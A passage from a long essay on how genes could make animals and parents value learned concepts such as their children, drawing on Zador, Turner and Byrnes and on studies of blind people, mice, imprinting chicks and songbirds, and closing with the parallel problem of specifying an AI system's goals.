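That wish can persist when no child is in sight, and it can conflict with more immediate responses. For example, a father may hold his crying daughter still for a vaccination, and a mother may encourage her son to take a job on another continent although she will miss him. Such choices depend on a concept of the child's interests that includes health, friendships and a future the parent may not live to see.

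In the imaging studies, the closest evidence for this wish is activity in brain regions that help people understand others. This activity suggests that parents think about what their infants feel or need, but a person can understand someone's needs without caring about them. The bonding questionnaires mostly measure parents' own feelings toward the infant, which are also not quite the same as this wish.

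Researchers could study the wish more directly by scanning parents while they choose between benefiting their child and having more contact with the child. If activity in the regions that respond to infant faces also predicted the choice to help, that would be some evidence that the response to faces and the wish are connected.

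## The argument that a genome cannot point to a learned concept

A mother can want her son to do well while he is on another continent and nothing she sees or hears reminds her of him. Her concept of him formed decades after her genome was fixed. The amount of information genes hold is one limit on how they could make her value that concept.

### How much information the genome holds

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compared the human genome with the information needed to list every connection in the brain. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the genome can hold about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or a little under a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ synapses each, or 10¹⁴ synapses in total. Recording which of the 10¹¹ neurons a synapse connects to takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. The whole list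 would therefore need:

10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits per synapse = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and the list leaves out how strong each connection is. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) puts the shortfall at five to six orders of magnitude for the cortex alone. Even the marbled lungfish's genome, more than 40 times the size of ours, would be about 15,000 times too small to list a human brain's connections.

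The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to specify which of its neurons connect. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table of their connections takes about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million. The wiring is largely identical in worms of the same inbred strain.

In larger brains, genes have to specify wiring rules instead of listing each connection. A very short rule, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", can determine a huge network. Zador also gives the example of the instruction "given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it as well as possible". The network that results from this one-sentence instruction contains a great deal of knowledge about Go that the instruction does not.

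The arithmetic therefore rules out a genome that lists the brain's connections, but it doesn't limit what development and learning can reliably produce. Closely related species of deer mice, for example, dig burrows of different lengths and shapes. Pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own.

### What a small "genome" can specify in an artificial network

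Zador called this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck". To study it, Shuvaev and colleagues used a small artificial network as the genome of a much larger one. Each neuron in the large network had a label made of ones and zeros, loosely modelled on the molecular tags that guide connections between real neurons. The small network took the labels of two neurons and calculated the strength of the connection between them.

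The team trained the large network on a task for several steps, then trained the small network to reproduce the large one's connections. They replaced the large network's connections with the small network's approximation and repeated the process. Finally, they measured how well the large network performed with the connections it had "inherited", before any further training. Guessing would be correct 10% of the time on both tasks in the table.

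| Task | Compression | Correct before further training | Correct in a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Recognizing handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When the team shuffled the inherited connections, performance on the digits fell to chance, so the small network had captured how the connections were arranged and not just their typical strengths. In a video game, performance before training remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

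Later work extends the result to other kinds of network. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that compressed recurrent networks, whose connections form loops, performed as well as uncompressed ones on two tasks. The overview in *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes Stöckl, Lang and Maass's model, which is closer to biology. They let simulated evolution adjust only how likely different cell types were to connect, and the resulting networks could control movement.

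These experiments show that a compact code can specify a detector for something fairly complicated, such as a handwritten 7. But the compression is far short of 600,000-fold, and the method feeds what each network learns back into its genome, which natural selection can't do directly. The task also stayed the same from one generation to the next, so a genome could perhaps encode a detector for faces this way, but not for the smell of a particular lamb.

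Shuvaev and colleagues also tested which parts of an inherited network are useful for a new task. They used layers from the network that sorted photographs to start a network that read house numbers. With an inherited first layer, the new network reached 50% correct after about 3.2 rounds of training, compared with 4.8 when the team copied that layer without compression. Inheriting the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random connections. Early layers detect features that most images share, while late layers are specific to the original categories. This is only one pair of tasks, but it suggests that specifying early sensory processing in the genome may help learning more than specifying particular concepts.

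### Turner's argument about neural addresses

Alex Turner works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. In 2022, his *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* made a different argument, about where the brain encodes a concept rather than how much information a genome holds.

Turner assumes that most of the cortex's initial connections are random, and that people learn concepts such as "death" or "my family" as they grow up. The neurons that encode a concept therefore depend on the person's experience. Even the broad area that processes language varies from person to person. A circuit that detects thoughts about family would need input from the neurons that encode "my family", but no gene can specify a connection to those neurons because nothing distinguishes them until the person has learned the concept. Turner therefore infers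 that the genome can't wire up a circuit that fires when a person thinks about family and stays silent otherwise. The same would apply to thoughts about cheating on a partner or about someone's higher status.

The senses differ from learned concepts because the cells that carry signals out of the eye are in a predictable place. Genes could connect a detector for cute faces to those cells and to reward. On this view, the inborn circuitry is fairly simple, and it influences the learning through which most human values develop.

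A larger genome would solve this problem only if it could specify the concept's own circuitry as well as the connections to it, so that the person didn't have to learn the concept. Room for more connections would not be enough, because the right connections would still depend on what the person learns.

Turner calls the problem information inaccessibility and thinks AI designers face it as well. Someone who wants an AI to value trees can't write a program, before training, that will reliably find the AI's concept of a tree. Turner concludes that at least one of three things must be true:

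- The problem can be solved, and the genome has solved it.
- The genome has solved it in a way that AI designers can't copy.
- The genome can't directly address the vast majority of human concepts.

Turner favours the last of these. People still end up caring about their families, so if he is right, there must be a way to shape values without first locating the concepts. Quintin Pope, who gave Turner feedback on the essay, expects that AI designers could use similar methods. One commenter pointed out that different answers could be right for different concepts.

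### Whether concepts form in predictable places

Some readers replied that genes could specify a connection to a concept by its position relative to the senses. Simple visual features such as edges have a predictable place in the cortex. If shapes always form at a certain position relative to edges, and the concept of a person at a certain position relative to shapes, the connection could reach roughly the right spot.

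Turner answers that people born blind develop very different functional areas, so their concept of a person should form somewhere else. A circuit that checks the usual location would then fail in them, yet they care about others as much as anyone does. Turner concludes that such a circuit either doesn't exist or isn't an important reason people care about each other.

But studies of people born blind suggest that some categories do have a predictable location. In *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex* (2017), 14 people born blind listened to sounds related to faces, bodies, scenes and objects. The sounds produced distinct patterns of activity in a high-level visual area, and these patterns predicted which category sighted people were looking at. The result also held for the participants born without eyes.

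In *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Teng and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of blind people while they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects. In the fusiform gyrus, where sighted people have a face-selective area, faces produced a stronger response than the other objects. According to MIT News' *Face-specific brain area responds to faces even in people born blind*, the 15 blind participants' responses were about as strong as those of sighted people touching the same faces.

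The team also measured how activity in the face area correlated with activity elsewhere in the brain. A model trained on these correlations in sighted people could predict the area's location in blind people, and vice versa. This supports the idea that long-range connections help determine where the face area forms. Two later studies converted images of faces into sound. *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution* (Arbel, Heimler and Amedi, 2022) and *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* (Plaza, Renier and colleagues, 2023) both found that blind people's fusiform gyrus responded preferentially to the faces.

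Experiments on monkeys show that a face area can have a predictable location without being innate. For *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (2017), Arcaro, Schade and colleagues raised three macaques without letting them see a face. Their human carers wore welders' masks. The monkeys did not develop normal face areas, although their areas for hands, bodies and scenes formed in roughly the usual places. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* reports that the monkeys' face-selective regions never became as strong as other monkeys', even after they had seen faces.

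Arcaro and colleagues explain the face area's usual location without an inborn template for faces. A map of the visual field is already present at birth, and young monkeys tend to look straight at faces, so they learn about faces in the part of the map that handles the centre of gaze. This can't be the whole explanation in humans, since people born blind have no centre of gaze. Perhaps connections determine where a face area can form, but it forms only with experience of faces through some sense. People born blind have touched faces, if only their own, whereas the monkeys had never seen a face before researchers tested them with images of faces.

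The location is also less exact in blind people than the early studies suggest. *Visual experience contributes to separation of face and language responses* tested 20 people born blind and found that responses to faces and language overlapped in the left hemisphere, whereas responses to faces and written words were separate in sighted people. If genes connected this area to reward, reading braille might make a blind person feel something like affection.

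*Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews many such findings. In people born blind, some visual areas keep roughly their usual preferences, but the visual cortex also responds during language and mathematics. Researchers still disagree about how much of this is a real change in what the cortex does.

This weakens Turner's example of blind people, because at least one relevant category, faces, keeps its usual location in the brain without sight. But an area that responds to faces doesn't encode the concept of a person, let alone "my family". The area identified by brain imaging contains a very large number of neurons, and learning must still determine which of them distinguish a daughter's face from a stranger's. Zador makes a similar distinction between the inborn "scaffolding" for faces and the particular faces a person learns.

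### Other ways to find a concept

A genome might also identify a concept by what activates it. One commenter on Turner's essay imagines a genome that encodes a few rough pictures of trees. The mature brain could then connect the drive to whichever neuron responded most strongly to those pictures. The commenter doesn't think the brain literally does this, but the example shows that a rough description could be enough to select a concept wherever in the brain it forms. Turner replied that complicated schemes like this tend to fail in practice.

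Another commenter proposes "proxy matching", in which a simple inborn circuit responds to roughly the right thing during a limited period. A learned circuit that responds at the same time then gradually takes over. The main example is imprinting, where the idea predicts mistakes such as chicks following a box or a human.

Turner objects that imprinting relies on cues that the senses detect directly, so the genome hasn't pointed to an inaccessible concept. The objection holds for a chick's inborn preference for a head and neck. But once the chick follows one hen and ignores others, something it learned controls its behavior. Imprinting therefore shows how a drive can come to target a learned representation, though not that the same process works for an abstract concept such as death.

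A third reply appeals to signals from inside the body. Animals had circuits for regulating hunger and avoiding danger long before mammals evolved a cortex. If the cortex learns partly by predicting what those circuits will do, its concepts become connected to the circuits during learning. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that this process gives the genome access to abstract concepts. Byrnes has developed a related idea in more detail, in which innate detectors train learned predictors.

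### How Turner's confidence changed

Turner first gave a probability of less than 4% that evolution had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people. After talking with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Turner raised the estimate to about 8%, though this figure was for the broader claim that the genome has access to several interesting mental events.

In August 2022, Turner lowered it to 3%, partly because of Lehrman's argument that calling a behavior innate doesn't explain how it develops. Lehrman's point is sound, but it is a weak reason for the change because it doesn't rule out development reliably producing a complicated result. Kuo's work on pecking, which Turner also mentions, is an example of development doing this without a detailed inborn plan.

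The largest change came in October 2024, when Turner raised the estimate to 30% because of gradient routing. This method trains an artificial network to learn chosen material in a chosen part of the network. If the brain can do something similar, genes could influence where a concept forms and then connect a drive to that place. Turner considers this possible but doesn't claim that the brain does it.

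Chicks may be the best biological example. The memory of the object a chick imprints on forms in the same small region, the IMM, in every chick studied. If most of what a chick learns there during the sensitive period is about its mother, genes would only need to connect the region to the circuits for following, without specifying which neurons will encode her. Nobody has shown that the chick's brain is wired this way, and the IMM may store other memories too. Still, the example suggests that a region's location can be predictable even when the neurons that encode a particular mother are not.

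### Whether parental care needs a concept detector

Much of parental care can rely on sensory cues, without a circuit that detects thoughts about offspring. Genes can specify the pathways that carry cues such as the smell and feel of a mouse pup or the amniotic fluid on a newborn lamb. Turner accepts this, writing in a reply that love for family doesn't seem very inaccessible to the genome, partly because some family members are usually close enough to sense.

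Turner's example of blind people also applies to the cute-face detector. Blind parents love their children without ever seeing them, so parental love can't depend on that detector alone. The example is less of a problem for an explanation based on sensory cues than for one based on a single concept detector, because a baby also cries, smells and feels warm.

Sensory cues explain less of a mother's concern for a son who has moved abroad. His face no longer has infant proportions, and much of the time she can't perceive him at all. Her concern must involve a learned representation of him, but the genome may not have had to locate that representation. When he was small and nearby, inborn responses to his face, voice and touch could have given value to whatever her brain was learning about him.

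### Direct access and reliable influence

Turner claims that the genome can't directly specify a circuit that detects a learned concept. Turner rejects the much stronger claim that the genome can't reliably cause people to value that concept, noting that people predictably come to value things like food, dogs and family. The essay's title makes the two claims easy to confuse, since "inaccessible" could mean either. In the discussion, Ngo objected that people might disagree about whether a given method is roundabout or specifies a value directly.

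A value can be nearly universal without the genome having any direct connection to the concept, such as an inborn detector for it. Nearly everyone comes to fear death, for example, but children often have to learn from adults that death isn't a long sleep. One reply to the essay argues that people could come to fear death simply because dying would prevent almost everything else they want.

Genetic evidence doesn't settle the question of direct access either. *The heritability of human values* criticizes Turner's argument using behavior genetics, the study of how genetic differences contribute to differences between people. If values are partly heritable, genes must affect them somehow. But mathematical ability also seems to be heritable, and Turner doubts that genes specify circuits for mathematics. Genes could instead affect how quickly certain brain regions learn, or how rewarding a person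 finds company.

Another commenter suggests looking for a gene that changes how people think about one thing, such as seeking power, and has no other noticeable effect. Such a gene would be evidence that the genome can finely control a concept, even if indirectly. It would be hard to find, because researchers would have to rule out effects on everything else.

For parental care, the weaker claim is plausible and the stronger one is false. Most parents come to value their particular children, including adopted children whose faces and voices the parents' genes could not have specified. This depends on circumstances that usually bring the right child and the right cues together. A genome can therefore produce lasting love for a child without containing any description of that child, but attachment can also form to the wrong object, as when a chick follows a red box.

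## Byrnes's account of innate detectors that train learned predictors

Steven Byrnes agrees with Turner that genes cannot specify a connection to the neurons that will later encode a learned concept, but thinks they don't need to. Genes can build a crude detector for something that usually accompanies the concept. A learning circuit can then find whichever neurons predict the detector's output. After that, thinking of the concept can set off the same reaction as the detector.

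Byrnes has developed this idea in a long series of online posts and in the preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (latest version May 2026). It is a theory about the whole brain, and Byrnes has not worked it out for parental care in particular.

### Two subsystems

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem.

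A part of the brain "learns from scratch", in Byrnes's sense, if its outputs help the animal no more often than chance until the animal has learned something. An artificial network that starts with random connection strengths also learns from scratch. So does the memory for events, which is very useful to an adult but useless before there are any events to remember.

Genes set the Learning Subsystem's learning rules, its large-scale wiring and the periods in which each part learns fastest, so it is not a blank slate. It can also learn from scratch without learning from the environment. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognize a good song but can't produce one. The bird learns to sing one by trial and error, and every member of the species ends up with a similar song.

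The Steering Subsystem can change with experience too, but in simpler ways. For example, one connection in the mouse hypothalamus strengthens when the mouse wins fights, which makes the mouse more aggressive. Byrnes compares this to a counter in a computer program, which stores a number but doesn't build up a model of anything.

This division explains why each subsystem would need its own sensory processing. Byrnes describes a circuit in the mouse brainstem that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another circuit that makes the mouse run away. The visual cortex may also learn to represent approaching birds, but genes can't specify in advance which of its neurons will do so. Visual signals therefore go to the superior colliculus in the midbrain as well as to the cortex, and sounds go to the inferior colliculus.

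### The symbol grounding problem

The Steering Subsystem can't represent most of the things people care about. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics hurts because it implies that she thinks the listener is stupid. Byrnes argues that the hurt depends on innate circuitry in the hypothalamus or brainstem, which has no concept of Rita or politics. The listener's understanding of the remark is a pattern of activity in the cortex, built from concepts learned over decades.

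The brain has a huge number of unlabeled learned patterns, and some of them must trigger the right innate reactions. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem. In the magazine Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone traces the term to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad.

An explanation of how the brain learns to connect innate drives to learned concepts has to say where the ground-truth signal comes from, since a learning circuit needs a correct answer against which to check its output. Knowing roughly which part of the cortex handles social information doesn't help much, because hearing that one person finds you cute can feel very different from hearing that someone else does, even though both involve much the same regions.

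### How a spider detector trains a predictor

Byrnes's main example is fear of spiders. Suppose a brainstem circuit detects small, skittering shapes and raises the heart rate in response. This innate detector would mistakenly fire at centipedes and miss an odd-looking spider that keeps still.

The detector also sends a ground-truth signal to a learned predictor, which Byrnes calls a "short-term predictor" or "Thought Assessor". The predictor receives input from much of what the person has learned about the world. If the detector fires and the predictor did not predict it, the inputs active at that moment gain influence over the predictor's output. Those inputs might represent the look of a spider, the word "spider" or the corner of the basement where spiders live.

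Eventually the predictor's output can trigger the reaction without the detector. If a friend says there is a spider on your back, your heart races even though you haven't seen or felt it. Byrnes calls this "defer-to-predictor mode".

Machine-learning researchers do something similar when they train a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in a network's internal activity. Both the probe and the predictor learn through training which activity represents the concept, so its location doesn't have to be specified in advance.

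Byrnes expects most of these predictors to be small clusters of neurons in the amygdala, the lateral septum and the shell of the nucleus accumbens. He is less sure about the training signal, which may pass through the edge of the ventral tegmental area and arrive as dopamine. Nobody has traced the whole circuit for any one reaction.

The innate circuitry can also overrule the predictor. Byrnes imagines a small child who meets an unfamiliar adult. A detector for adult humans makes the child afraid by default, and a predictor learns to expect fear of this person. But the adult stays, nothing bad happens and the child has a new toy to play with. The fear subsides, which corrects the predictor, and at the next meeting the child expects to feel relaxed. A virgin mouse might get over an initial dislike of pups in a similar way. Byrnes offers the child example as an exercise and isn't confident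 that children work this way.

### What keeps the predictor from learning the wrong thing

The person may be thinking about something else when the spider appears. The November 2025 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes someone daydreaming about Taylor Swift. If the predictor linked the fear to whatever was active in the cortex, this person would become afraid of Taylor Swift.

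Byrnes's solution is that the detector also controls attention. It turns the eyes and head towards the spider and forces the cortex to process what the eyes see, which pushes out the daydream. The predictor then learns mostly about the spider. Byrnes removed the example in 2026 after deciding that the explanation was partly wrong, but still thinks the problem is real and that the brain solves it partly through attention.

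Attention doesn't make the learning perfectly selective. One reader objected that someone who sees a spider land on an exercise bike does not become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes replied that the person probably does become afraid of them, but too slightly to notice. Seeing several spiders on several bikes would strengthen the fear, while many uneventful encounters with bikes would erase it.

The brain could also vary a predictor's learning rate from moment to moment. The 2026 version of the preprint applies this idea to a predictor that takes a person's concepts of their own bodily feelings as input. While the person attends to their body, the concept of agitation is active when they are agitated, so the predictor can learn the association. While they read a novel about a furious man, the concept of fury may be active although their body is fairly calm. If the predictor kept learning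 then, it would start to unlearn the association. Byrnes therefore proposes that its learning rate drops to zero whenever attention is away from the body. The predictor still produces an output, but its connections stay fixed.

### The compassion and spite circuit

Innate circuitry could use an output produced while the learning rate is zero as a signal of what someone else seems to feel. Byrnes proposes that almost all animals have innate detectors for members of their own species, or conspecifics, based on sight, sound, smell or touch. These detectors trigger a "thinking of a conspecific" flag, which Byrnes renamed the "social attention reflex" in April 2026. Byrnes's best guess is that it is located in one of the small groups of neurons in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, the region that contains the galanin neurons.

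The reflex directs attention to the other person and briefly away from one's own body. Suppose Zoe walks in looking stressed. Her appearance activates the observer's concept of stress, which normally tracks the observer's own stress but momentarily does not. The predictor responds to the concept as usual. The reflex opens a gate that lets innate circuits treat the predictor's output as information about Zoe.

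Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It is involuntary, lasts a fraction of a second, and needn't involve kindness. In envy, for example, another person's happiness is unpleasant.

The compassion and spite circuit combines this signal with two others. One represents whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and the other how much is at stake in dealing with them, which Byrnes links to a brief rise in arousal. A simplified formula is:

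reward = arousal × friendship × apparent pleasure

The friendship value is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and the apparent pleasure value is negative if the person seems to suffer. If arousal is 2, seeing a friend (+1) who seems moderately unhappy (−0.5) produces a reward of 2 × 1 × (−0.5) = −1, which is unpleasant. Seeing an enemy (−1) in the same state produces a reward of +1, a spiteful pleasure. Byrnes describes the circuit in diagrams rather than a formula, and notes that very high arousal can also be unpleasant by itself.

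Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want to be liked. It is most active when someone makes eye contact or starts a conversation. At those moments the other person is usually thinking about you, so any pleasure they feel tends to be about you.

Byrnes calls the division into two subsystems and the basic idea of learned predictors "rock-solid", but describes the social circuits as much more speculative. The evidence from animals is limited. Rats will free a trapped companion, but only one they are friendly with, as Byrnes's account predicts. Byrnes points out that a simpler mechanism could explain this behavior. For instance, rats may squeak in a particular way when they are happy and find the sound rewarding.

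The circuit could help explain why a mother worries about a grown son on another continent. When he was an infant, his face, smell and touch might have triggered a strong friendship signal, and a predictor might then have learned to reproduce that signal whenever she thinks of him. Imagining him lonely would be unpleasant even though he is far away. This explanation goes beyond Byrnes's account, and no experiment has tested it.

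The explanation is also incomplete. On Byrnes's account, social instincts can respond directly only to what someone seems to feel, because the Steering Subsystem doesn't use information about, say, what the person can see. But parents also want things for a child that the child may never feel, such as protection from a disease. That wish would have to come from thoughts about how the child would feel if they fell ill, or from values the parent has learned in other ways. A parent could also escape the unpleasant feeling by not thinking about the child. Byrnes acknowledges that people sometimes avoid thinking about others for this reason, so his account alone doesn't explain why most parents don't.

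### An illustration with a mouse and a pup

The basic mechanism is easier to see in a mouse. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration, not fitted to data.

Suppose a virgin female has innate detectors for the smell and feel of a pup. They send a ground-truth signal *g* of 1 when she touches a pup and 0 when there isn't one. Her predictor has two inputs, the cry (*x*₁) and the rustle of bedding (*x*₂), each of which is 1 when she hears the sound and 0 when she doesn't. Its prediction is:

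*p* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the strengths of the two connections and start at zero. After each event, each weight changes by:

Δ*w*ᵢ = η(*g* − *p*)*x*ᵢ

The learning rate η is 0.5. In each round, the mouse first hears rustling and a cry, and touches the pup while it is still crying. Later in the round, she hears only rustling and finds no pup.

At the first contact, the prediction is 0 and the error is 1, so both weights rise to 0.5. When she then hears rustling alone, the prediction is 0.5 but there is no pup, so the error is −0.5 and the weight for rustling falls to 0.25. The weight for the cry stays at 0.5 because she didn't hear a cry. At the second contact, the prediction is 0.75 and the error is only 0.25.

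| Rounds completed | Response to the cry alone | Response to rustling alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

If a response of 0.7 is enough to trigger retrieval, after three rounds the cry can trigger it before she smells or touches anything. The learning rule is not specific to cries, so the predictor would have learned to respond to an artificially slowed call or a bell in the same way.

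The arithmetic resembles that of a reward prediction error, but the mouse learns that the cry means a pup is near, rather than just that the cry is good. Her response can then depend on her hormones and hunger. A male could keep the same predictor when he becomes a father, and the cry that once led him to attack would now lead him to care for the pup. This works only if the predictor learns from a signal that a pup is present. If it learned from the caring reaction, a new father would have to learn the cry again.

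The rule also predicts that the mouse should unlearn its response to the cry if the cry stops leading to pups. With these numbers, each recorded cry without a pup would halve the response. Within ten minutes, the mothers that McRae and colleagues tested did lose their preference for a speaker playing calls, though they may just have become used to the sound.

### How well the account fits the evidence on pups

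Several findings fit Byrnes's account but don't favour it over simpler ones, because ordinary reward learning explains them equally well. Smell and touch contribute to retrieval and are plausible innate cues. Virgins living with a litter learned calls with unnatural timing, as a learned predictor would. Silencing dopamine neurons during contact with a pup slowed learning, as expected if dopamine carries the ground-truth signal.

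Signals about pup odor also travel from the amygdala to the auditory cortex and shape its response to calls. The brain therefore combines the proposed ground truth, odor, with the proposed learned input, the calls. But Byrnes's account mainly needs a connection in the other direction, which carries information about the calls to a predictor that smell and touch can train. The known connection may improve how the cortex processes pup calls without allowing the calls to influence the hypothalamus.

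*On oxytocin-sensitive neurons in auditory cortex* discusses pup retrieval. Byrnes first thought that oxytocin served as the ground-truth signal, marking the cortical neurons that were active during a call so that they could then alert the hypothalamus. He later came to favour the view that oxytocin increases attention to sounds in general. The auditory cortex would then provide input to predictors elsewhere, probably in the amygdala, the medial prefrontal cortex or the ventral striatum, or else act through the inferior colliculus. Byrnes leaves open which of these routes matters, which is the most important part of the explanation.

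Calls reach oxytocin neurons through the thalamus, and this route is harder to interpret. Most of its auditory input comes from the inferior colliculus, which fits the idea that the Steering Subsystem has its own auditory processing. But calls clearly activate the oxytocin neurons in mothers and not in virgins. If pregnancy strengthens the connection, it could be an innate circuit that hormones switch on, which would be consistent with Byrnes's account. If experience with calls strengthens it, some of the learning may happen outside the places where Byrnes expects to find predictors.

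Hormones change the galanin neurons during pregnancy, and females that first meet a pup shortly before giving birth already care for it. These findings are compatible with Byrnes's account, which allows for innate changes in the hypothalamus, but they leave less for the learned predictor to explain. The predictor may be important for virgins and for responding to a distant pup, while a first-time mother could begin caring with little help from it.

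Imprinting is a harder case. Byrnes suggests that when a gosling's brainstem detects something roughly like a mother, it trains a predictor on whatever the gosling is seeing. This goes further than Johnson and Morton's account, in which the inborn preference only directs the chick's attention. It also explains why a young bird can imprint on a box, if the detector is crude enough. But after researchers applied electrical pulses to chicks' IMM, the chicks approached a light that flashed at the same rate, although no mother-like object had been present to trigger a detector. The training signal might be on by default during the sensitive period, or the stimulation might have activated it. If neither is true, chicks can imprint without it.

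### The dispute over learning from scratch

The auditory cortex of naive virgin mice already responds best to calls with typical timing, which seems to conflict with the claim that the cortex starts out useless. Byrnes could reply that these mice heard their littermates' calls as pups and could have learned from them. Byrnes's claim is also about useful outputs, so the cortex may still be biased to learn some patterns more easily than others. A naive virgin that hears a typical call but doesn't retrieve the pup hasn't yet benefited from this tuning.

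The second reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to test, because almost any inborn tuning could count as a bias as long as the animal doesn't act on it.

Byrnes offers several kinds of evidence for learning from scratch. Some infancy researchers argue that the cortex doesn't control newborns' movements. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, for example, wrote in 2023 that cortical control of the eyes, face, head and limbs is absent at birth and emerges slowly. Byrnes also warns that studies of infants are difficult to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, since babies also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and music. Learning is also hard to rule out in older infants, since even a three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds.

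Another argument is that different parts of the cortex have a similar structure. The same basic circuit seems to handle vision, language and planning, which makes sense if it is a general learning system that receives different inputs. Byrnes also points to the roughly 50 billion granule cells in the cerebellum, which mix their inputs in combinations that seem partly random. If the mixing is random, the cells that receive the results can't use them until they have learned what the combinations mean. In fruit flies, even genetically identical individuals differ in the wiring of a comparable layer.

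According to Byrnes, evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably disagree, because they think the cortex contains specialized inborn systems. Others compare evolution to the pretraining of an artificial network and think it gives the cortex useful abilities before any experience. The experiments by Shuvaev and colleagues show that this is possible in principle, since their small "genome" could specify a large network that recognized most handwritten digits without training. One reader of Byrnes's series argued similarly that animals have seen edges for as long as they have had eyes, so evolution would have favored a visual cortex with some inborn ability to process them.

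Byrnes says most neuroscientists have never explicitly asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch, so it is hard to tell how many would agree with him. The strict version of the claim remains uncertain because the best data on newborns are about movement rather than perception.

Learned predictors don't have to start from scratch. In the comments on *The short-term predictor*, a reader suggested that genes might set some of a predictor's initial connections, so that it works a little at first and improves with experience. Byrnes recalled a possible example in fruit flies, where some output neurons receive signals that seem to bypass the randomly mixed layer. Such a predictor would still need a ground-truth signal to learn concepts that genes could not specify in advance.

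### What happens when the child changes

In Byrnes's sketch of imprinting, the predictor learns for a few hours after hatching and then stops permanently. A commenter on *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* objected that such a short learning period can't be enough for attachments in general. A child's face, voice and size change, but the parents still love the child. The parents' own concepts change too, so a predictor that never updated might gradually stop tracking the neurons it had learned to rely on.

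Byrnes replied that the sketch was about geese, and that human family bonds may work quite differently. Learned representations may also be more stable in brains than in artificial networks, which are known to lose old knowledge as they learn new things. If the representations drift, Byrnes sees no easy solution, because the predictor no longer has an independent ground truth. It could train itself on its own confident answers, treating 95% certainty as 100%. That might keep it responding to the right individual or slowly lead it to respond to noise. Byrnes also suggests that an older gosling could switch to another mechanism, such as a preference for very familiar geese.

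Even in birds, learning seems less abrupt than the sketch implies. *Imprinting and Attachment* describes young birds building a composite picture of a parent from many views, and suggests they may actively seek new views. Thyroid hormone can also let older chicks imprint, so the learning system doesn't always shut down permanently.

The objection is less serious for parents who live with their child. They see, hear and touch the child every day, which could provide fresh training as the child grows, much as a ewe probably updates her memory of her lamb's changing smell. The objection is more serious for the mother whose son has moved abroad, because her attachment would have to rest on stable representations or on some other source of value.

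### Marblestone's case, and what would count against the account

Marblestone argues in Asterisk that a learning system needs an architecture, a learning rule and training signals, and that researchers understand the training signals least. Evolution can't train an animal on survival or reproduction directly, because the feedback would come too late, so it has to provide many intermediate signals. Marblestone presents Byrnes's learned predictors as a way to connect these signals to learned concepts.

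Some of the support for Byrnes's account is anatomical. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if genes specify those regions in detail and the cortex relies on learning. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, so even a small brain can train many predictors separately. Neither finding shows what the brain learns from these signals, and a region could have many cell types because it controls many bodily functions.

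Songbirds provide a closer parallel. A young bird memorizes an adult's song and then practises until its own song matches. The bird's dopamine neurons respond according to how close each note comes to the memorized version, and these error signals weaken when the bird sings to a potential mate. An innate drive to copy a song therefore depends on a memory that the genome could not have contained.

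Computer models can also learn more complex concepts from simple cues. In 2012, Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman built a system that started with a detector for one object making another move. It used this cue to learn what hands look like, and then used hands to learn where people are looking. Marblestone nevertheless describes Byrnes's theory as "far from validated in its details" and thinks testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects.

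Researchers could already test this account in mice by playing an unfamiliar sound to naive virgins whenever they touch a pup, while blocking the signals from pup odor and touch in half of them. If the blocked group learned to search for pups at the sound as quickly as the others, those signals could not be the ground truth. Researchers could also look in the amygdala, septum and nucleus accumbens for neurons that begin to respond to the sound during training and that project to the hypothalamus. Failing to find any would count against Byrnes's version, though the predictor might be somewhere else.

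Testing whether the cortex learns from scratch would require mice that had never heard a pup call, including their own and their littermates'. If these mice retrieved a calling pup the first time they heard one, an innate detector in the brainstem could explain it. But if they did this only when their auditory cortex was working, and other sounds did not have the same effect, the cortex would be contributing something useful that it had not learned from calls.

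## Specifying an AI's goals over concepts it has learned

As Turner argued, a designer who wants an AI system to value something like people's welfare has much the same problem as a genome, because welfare exists in the system only as a learned representation. Training can produce a system that understands welfare well and talks sensibly about it without caring about it.

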